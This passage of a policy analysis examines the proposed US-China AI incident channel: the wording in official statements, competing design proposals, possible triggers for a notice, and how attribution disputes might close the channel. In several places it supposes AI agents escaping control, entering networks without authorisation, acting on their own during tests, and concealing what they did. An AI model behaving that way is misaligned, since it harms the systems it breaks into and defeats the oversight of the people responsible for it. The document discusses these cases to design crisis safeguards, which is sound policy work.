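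Most of these differences are small. A meeting in October would have fit the American wording but not the Chinese. The White House treated the dialogue as already existing, while Beijing recorded an agreement to create it. Neither government said the incident channel existed yet.

The two governments' different names for the technology could matter more. According to the American points, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), the leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" for "the applicable emerging technologies". The Chinese text contains no such agreement. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that China's foreign ministry, when asked about the term, said it "respects the US side's wording". The Trump administration uses the new term for AI in general, so the two governments probably mean the same thing. But an official who wanted to stay silent about an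 incident could argue that an agent that reads file names in a health portal is not a superintelligence.

Neither government defined "incident" or specified who would answer a message, how quickly, or what the recipient would have to do next. Stephen Wu, an investment manager quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, a market crash or an intrusion that used AI. The September agreement lacks the delivery rules of the 1963 hotline memorandum and the compulsory notices of the 1971 agreement.

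China's ministry also announced that the two countries' armed forces would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", but it did not mention AI in that part of the announcement. The governments may therefore end up with two new arrangements under different officials, and a model that escaped from a military command system could fall under either or neither.

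### Bessent's account and the November round

Bessent described the channel again on 10 November, in prepared remarks to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, a Straits Times report that ChinaTechNews (2026) reposted, says he called it a direct channel for the two sides to alert each other to "serious incidents". He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected them to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release.

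His threshold had changed since September, when he spoke of threats to national security. A serious incident could be much less grave, such as a model bringing down a regional bank. Preventing misunderstanding addresses the damage from escalation, but of the items on his list, only the exchange on testing might keep a misaligned system from escaping.

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent described what they agreed on human control of military decisions, and Xi called for closer communication on AI risks, but neither statement settled how the incident channel would work. The Korea Times had expected this meeting to be the "next exchange" the White House promised (*Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026), but officials were preparing a separate round.

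United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, an undated report in a Taiwanese newspaper, gives the date of that round as 27 November but names no source for it. It adds that He and Bessent had chaired the first round in September and that their teams had since discussed the agenda and participants, in person and online. On 24 November, a caption in Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article in the Chinese outlet Caixin, still described the round as scheduled for November. These reports do not establish that the delegations met on the 27th, or what they agreed if they did.

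The leaders next planned to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. On the evidence up to 24 November, the two countries had committed to building the channel but had not yet built it or settled its design.

### A dialogue modelled on maritime talks

Godek and Elmgren, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, propose the most ambitious design. In their AI Risk and Incident Dialogue, officials would agree on definitions of AI risks and incidents, share information routinely, draw up procedures for notifying each other, and review incidents together afterward. Appointed representatives would lead a coordinating group, with subgroups for technical officials, industry and cybersecurity specialists from both civilian and military bodies. The two countries would introduce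 the dialogue in phases.

Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss encounters between their ships and aircraft. The agreement does not itself give a captain rules to follow or a line to call during an encounter. Godek and Elmgren conclude from such precedents that the two countries can sustain a dialogue if they meet regularly, keep the subject narrow and both see some use in it.

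The maritime talks have not been reliable, though. China cancelled them in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in April 2024. The balloon crisis of February 2023 happened during that gap of about twenty months. But the talks did resume, and restarting talks that already have a delegation and an agenda is easier than setting up new ones. If talks on AI were interrupted for twenty months, several generations of models would be released in the meantime.

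A more basic weakness of the maritime comparison is that, after an intrusion by an AI agent, the two governments might not agree on whether a person, a company or a state was behind it. When a Chinese fighter flies too close to an American aircraft, both sides know whose aircraft they were, so the officers argue about what the pilots did and who should have given way. A review of an AI intrusion cannot get far until the governments agree on who was behind it. Shared definitions would help a little by giving reviewers a common way to record that this is not yet known.

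Including industry is the best feature of this design. In the civilian variant, the company holds the records, so diplomats meeting alone would have to refer every technical question to it. Godek and Elmgren would leave military AI in the physical world, such as drones, to adapted versions of existing defence channels.

### A narrower channel for technical facts

Elmgren and Koh, also at the institute, propose a smaller channel that would be quicker to build. It would be voluntary, be used only for communication and impose no enforceable commitments. It would cover misuse by non-state actors, model theft, malfunctions, loss of control and unintended cross-border effects. They name loss of control explicitly, which neither government did in September.

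One proposal would house the American end of the channel in the State Department, with technical support from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main point of contact with the leading developers. The State Department already runs the American Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, so it has experience staffing a line day and night. An equivalent center for AI might have a director from State and a deputy from CAISI. In Beijing, the foreign ministry would work with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates AI and oversees security assessments of models before their release.

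These are good choices for the civilian variant. If Beijing reported an intrusion, an official at CAISI could probably reach the right person at OpenAI or Google within minutes. The same choices suit the military variant less well. Elmgren and Koh prefer civilian agencies because military ones are more likely to stop talking when relations worsen. But a civilian official may not know that a secret military model exists, and could honestly deny that any American system was involved.

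The governments have so far chosen different people to negotiate: Bessent, who runs the Treasury, and He, who is responsible for trade talks. Both can reach their presidents quickly, which would help in a crisis, but testing AI models is not the main work of either ministry. Their involvement also exposes the channel to trade disputes. The two countries' trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and on 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips. Global Times reports that two Chinese ministries opposed the restriction. The preparations described by United Daily News apparently went on anyway, which is a modest sign that the channel can continue despite a dispute over chips.

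Elmgren and Koh want the two sides to use the line often for non-emergency exchanges, so that the staff know each other before an incident. They would base the notices on a shared template that draws on existing public schemes for recording AI incidents.

Other organisations have proposed different parts of the system. In a study of nuclear command, the Institute for Security and Technology suggested an international forensic body and emergency teams that deal directly with each other. Its CATALINK would give leaders a secure line. The Center for American Progress has called for talks on loss of control, which fit more naturally in the dialogue than in the channel.

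| Proposal | Who reports | What triggers a message | What they share | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Godek and Elmgren's dialogue | Officials, with industry represented in a subgroup | Left for the two sides to define | Information on risks, incidents and domestic rules | Consultation and review |
| Elmgren and Koh's channel | The civilian agencies at each end | An event that needs an urgent, large-scale response | Technical facts, without attribution or intelligence | Nothing compulsory |
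| Linked emergency teams | National response teams | A crisis | Whatever the teams need to respond | A response the teams coordinate |
| International forensic body | The victim or the investigators | A cyberattack of unknown origin | Forensic records | A finding on responsibility |
| CATALINK | National leaders | A leader's own judgement | A short text message | Whatever the leaders decide |

None of these designs obliges the originating state to switch anything off. They differ most usefully in what would trigger a message.

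### Choosing the trigger

Elmgren and Koh define an incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent large-scale response. Two analysts suggested other thresholds in interviews with VOA. Paul Triolo, the China consultant, thinks a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI attack that shuts down a hospital.

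The choice of threshold would determine which of the events below would have triggered a message if each had crossed between China and the United States.

| Event | Triolo: unauthorised access | Chan: serious harm | Elmgren and Koh: danger that needs a large response | Bessent in September: threat to national security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent takes file names from a health portal | Yes | No | No | Probably not |
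| Hundreds of agents break into an AI platform | Yes | Doubtful | Doubtful | Possibly |
| A model shuts down a hospital network | Yes | Yes | Probably | Possibly |
| A model enters an early-warning network and changes nothing | Yes | No | Possibly | Yes |

The early-warning case shows the danger of waiting for harm, because events would meet Chan's threshold only after a government had reacted to finding the model. Bessent's threshold would cover this case, but someone would first have to judge what threatens national security, and Chinese and American officials would probably disagree.

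Triolo's trigger fits a misaligned system best, because it depends on what the agent did rather than how much damage resulted. It would generate more messages, including some about trivial events. Two small offices could easily handle the known breaches of 2026, which number fewer than a dozen or so, but many more companies will be running agents in a few years. Officials could sort the messages by urgency instead of discarding the minor ones, so a message about a health portal could wait until the next working day. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, told VOA that an incident affecting nuclear command or similarly critical infrastructure should quickly reach both countries' leaders.

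### When nobody knows who is responsible

Elmgren and Koh have a sound reason for excluding "clearly adversarial, state-attributed incidents" from their channel. China and the United States constantly spy on each other's networks, and complaints about the spying could take up all the technical staff's time.

The exclusion does no harm before anyone is blamed, since an unexplained intrusion does not "clearly" fall under it, but it causes trouble afterward. Suppose Chinese investigators trace an intrusion into a bank's network to servers rented by an American company. On the first day, Beijing uses the channel to ask what is happening. On the second, a Chinese ministry decides that Washington ordered the attack, so the channel no longer covers the incident. On the third, the company finds records showing that its agent left a test on its own. The American officials who can explain those records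 and the Chinese officials who can check them work on the channel that no longer covers the incident, so the explanation has to go through diplomats who cannot assess it or over the leaders' hotline.

So the affected state's suspicion can close the channel through which it would learn if that suspicion was wrong. Researcher Christopher LaRoche identified this gap in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists on 15 November. The Straits Times quotes him as saying that if agents entered sensitive infrastructure in either country, "it is unclear how Beijing or Washington would assure the other" that no deliberate attack was under way.

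The illustrative figures used earlier for denials and evidence give a rough idea of the downside. If the affected state correctly judges, in each of 100 crises, that there is a 70 per cent chance its rival ordered the intrusion, the rival is guilty in 70 cases and innocent in 30. An innocent government can produce hard-to-fake evidence 90 per cent of the time, and a guilty one 5 per cent.

- With the channel open, 27 innocent governments (0.9 × 30) clear themselves, and three or four guilty ones (0.05 × 70 = 3.5) escape blame.
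- With the channel closed to any incident that the affected state considers more likely than not to be an attack, nobody clears themselves unless the evidence arrives some other way.

The exclusion therefore saves the affected state from being deceived three or four times, but leaves it wrongly suspicious 27 times. Hearing the evidence helps less if the model has concealed what it did. If an innocent government can produce the evidence only 20 per cent of the time, six innocent governments clear themselves and the same three or four guilty ones deceive the affected state. Even then, the affected state is better off hearing the evidence, provided it gives that evidence less weight.

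Restricting the channel to accidents would give both messages and silence a political meaning, even though the rule is meant to keep politics out. A government that used the channel would appear to concede that the incident was an accident. Beijing might avoid asking a technical question because its own hardliners would call the question an admission, and Washington might read Beijing's silence as an accusation.

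Elmgren and Koh would also keep attribution out of the channel, which suggests a better rule. The two governments could agree to open the channel based on what happened to the victim's systems, whoever was responsible, and to keep exchanging technical facts until both think the AI system is contained. Accusations would go through diplomats or leaders at the same time. A clause could state that a message is neither an admission of responsibility nor a promise not to retaliate. This would separate technical discussion of an event from accusations about it, whereas the present proposal separates two kinds of event. The 1971 agreement's duty to report "unexplained" incidents works in much the same way.

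The channel would still have to exclude ordinary espionage, and this would require different triggers for the originating state and the affected state, because they know different things. If a company tells an American agency that the company's AI agent has entered a Chinese network, the agency knows that it did not order the intrusion, so the rules could require it to report any such entry, however trivial. The Chinese victim sees only one intrusion among many, so the rules could let China use the channel only when the intruder has reached critical systems or appears to be acting autonomously and spreading. Washington would then have to report an agent in a Chinese health portal, but Beijing would not raise every theft of documents.

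The best argument for the exclusion is that an open channel could help an attacker. If Beijing told Washington which machines it had found compromised, and Washington had ordered the attack, American operators would learn which of their tools were still hidden. Beijing could limit that risk by disclosing little at first, perhaps only the time and the address from which the traffic came. That would be enough for an innocent recipient to start searching a company's records. A guilty recipient would learn that its victim had noticed something, which would help it, but less than the full list would. The originating state could then disclose more, since it has the most to gain from doing so if it is innocent.

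Under this revised rule, even a government that had lost control of its own spying agent could send a warning that gave technical facts without explaining why the agent was there.

### Objections in Washington and Beijing

According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September summit's limited results may already be close to the most the two governments can achieve. The United States is ahead in AI, but China is near enough to believe it can catch up, so each has reason to fear that cooperation will help the other. He still thinks a dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and serve as a confidence-building measure.

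His objection is stronger against joint limits on AI development than against alerts, because a government can report an escaped agent without slowing its own research. Trump made roughly the same distinction. He accepted the channel in September but told reporters that the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or more and said he was "not looking to open it up". Chan told AFP that this confidence gives Trump more room to approve AI talks. If so, he could have less room to approve them as China catches up.

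Both governments also have to worry about what an alert reveals. Triolo told VOA that an incident channel could stay useful when tensions are high, but that its durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. The Hugging Face case is somewhat reassuring because the two companies matched credentials and a server's name without needing the model's weights or a description of its training. A template for notices could include such details and leave out the model's identity unless the recipient needed it to stop the system.

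Triolo's other condition, domestic reporting by companies, is harder to meet, and a channel without it could mislead. If Washington sent no alerts for a year, Beijing might conclude that nothing had happened or that the Americans were hiding incidents, when American officials had not heard of any.

Beijing also has reservations. At a briefing on 28 September, a foreign reporter told the foreign ministry that China had long favoured broad, multilateral governance of AI, while Washington wanted a limited arrangement for safety and alerts, and that the new mechanism looked more like the American idea. According to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026), the spokesman, Guo Jiakun, answered that the UN should remain the main forum for governing AI and that China was also willing to keep talking to the United States through the new dialogue. He did not say whether China had changed its position. VOA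 quotes Trump as rejecting "any form of globalist regulation", so the two governments may be building the same channel as part of quite different plans for governing AI.

Chinese negotiators also have reason to wonder what the Americans want from the talks. Within six months, US officials had spoken of keeping models from non-state actors, of alerts about threats to national security, and of avoiding misunderstandings and comparing tests. In Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, Trump says that both leaders want regulations, but two months earlier he had called for no brakes. Chinese officials and state-backed media had dismissed some American warnings about AI as fearmongering meant to preserve the US lead, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*. But an analysis published by Fudan University (2026) after the May summit called the long-term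 prospects for cooperation promising.

Beijing might also ask for concessions in return for joining, as Elmgren and Koh warn it has done with earlier mechanisms. They say the best protection against this is for both governments to fear the same dangers about equally. Xi's repeated calls for emergency planning suggest that they may. But a government that thinks its rival's companies are more likely to lose control of a model will expect to receive more alerts than it sends, so it will value the channel differently. Every developer known to have had a model break into outside systems so far in 2026 is American.

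VOA interviewed Sisson and Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University before the November round, and both had modest hopes for it. Bresnick wanted the two sides to begin by discussing how each sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them. They could start with the incidents of 2026 without revealing anything new, because most of the facts are already public. Officials from both countries could take the Medicare intrusion, imagine that the portal belonged to a Chinese ministry, and each write the notice they would have wanted to receive. Comparing the drafts would soon show whether they agreed on what counts as an incident.
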